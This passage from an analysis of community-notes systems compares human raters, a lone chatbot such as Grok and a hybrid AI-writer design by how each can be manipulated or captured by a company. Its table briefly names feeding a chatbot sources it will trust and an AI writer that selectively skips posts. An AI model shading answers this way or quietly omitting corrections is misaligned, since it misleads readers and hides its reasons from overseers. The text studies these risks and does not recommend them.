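| People write and rate, open data (X before AI writers) | A few raters to hide a marginal note; apparent support from both sides to show a bad one | Must change the scoring or falsify the records | Coordinated votes, and statuses that don't match the ratings |
| People write and rate, closed data (Meta) | Much the same | Can change the scoring privately | Little beyond the displayed notes |
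| A chatbot answers alone (Grok) | Sources that the model will find and trust | Can change one instruction | The answers, and the prompt if the company publishes the real one |
| AI and people write, people rate (X today) | The same raters, or a successful AI writer that chooses posts selectively | Needs raters' approval to show a bad note, but can omit good ones alone | Votes and statuses, but not why a model skipped a post |

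The hybrid offers much more protection than a chatbot against a company that wants to publish something false, because the company would have to influence its own model and also win over, or impersonate, raters on both sides. Its protection against a company that wants to block a correction depends on the remaining independent writers. If none of them writes a note on the post, the company only has to keep its own software from writing one.

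The hybrid can be easier to capture than its number of stages suggests. For the Community Writer's notes, X runs every stage from the feed to the rating notifications, so an order from its leadership could affect them all. Only the raters and the competing writers are outside X's direct control.
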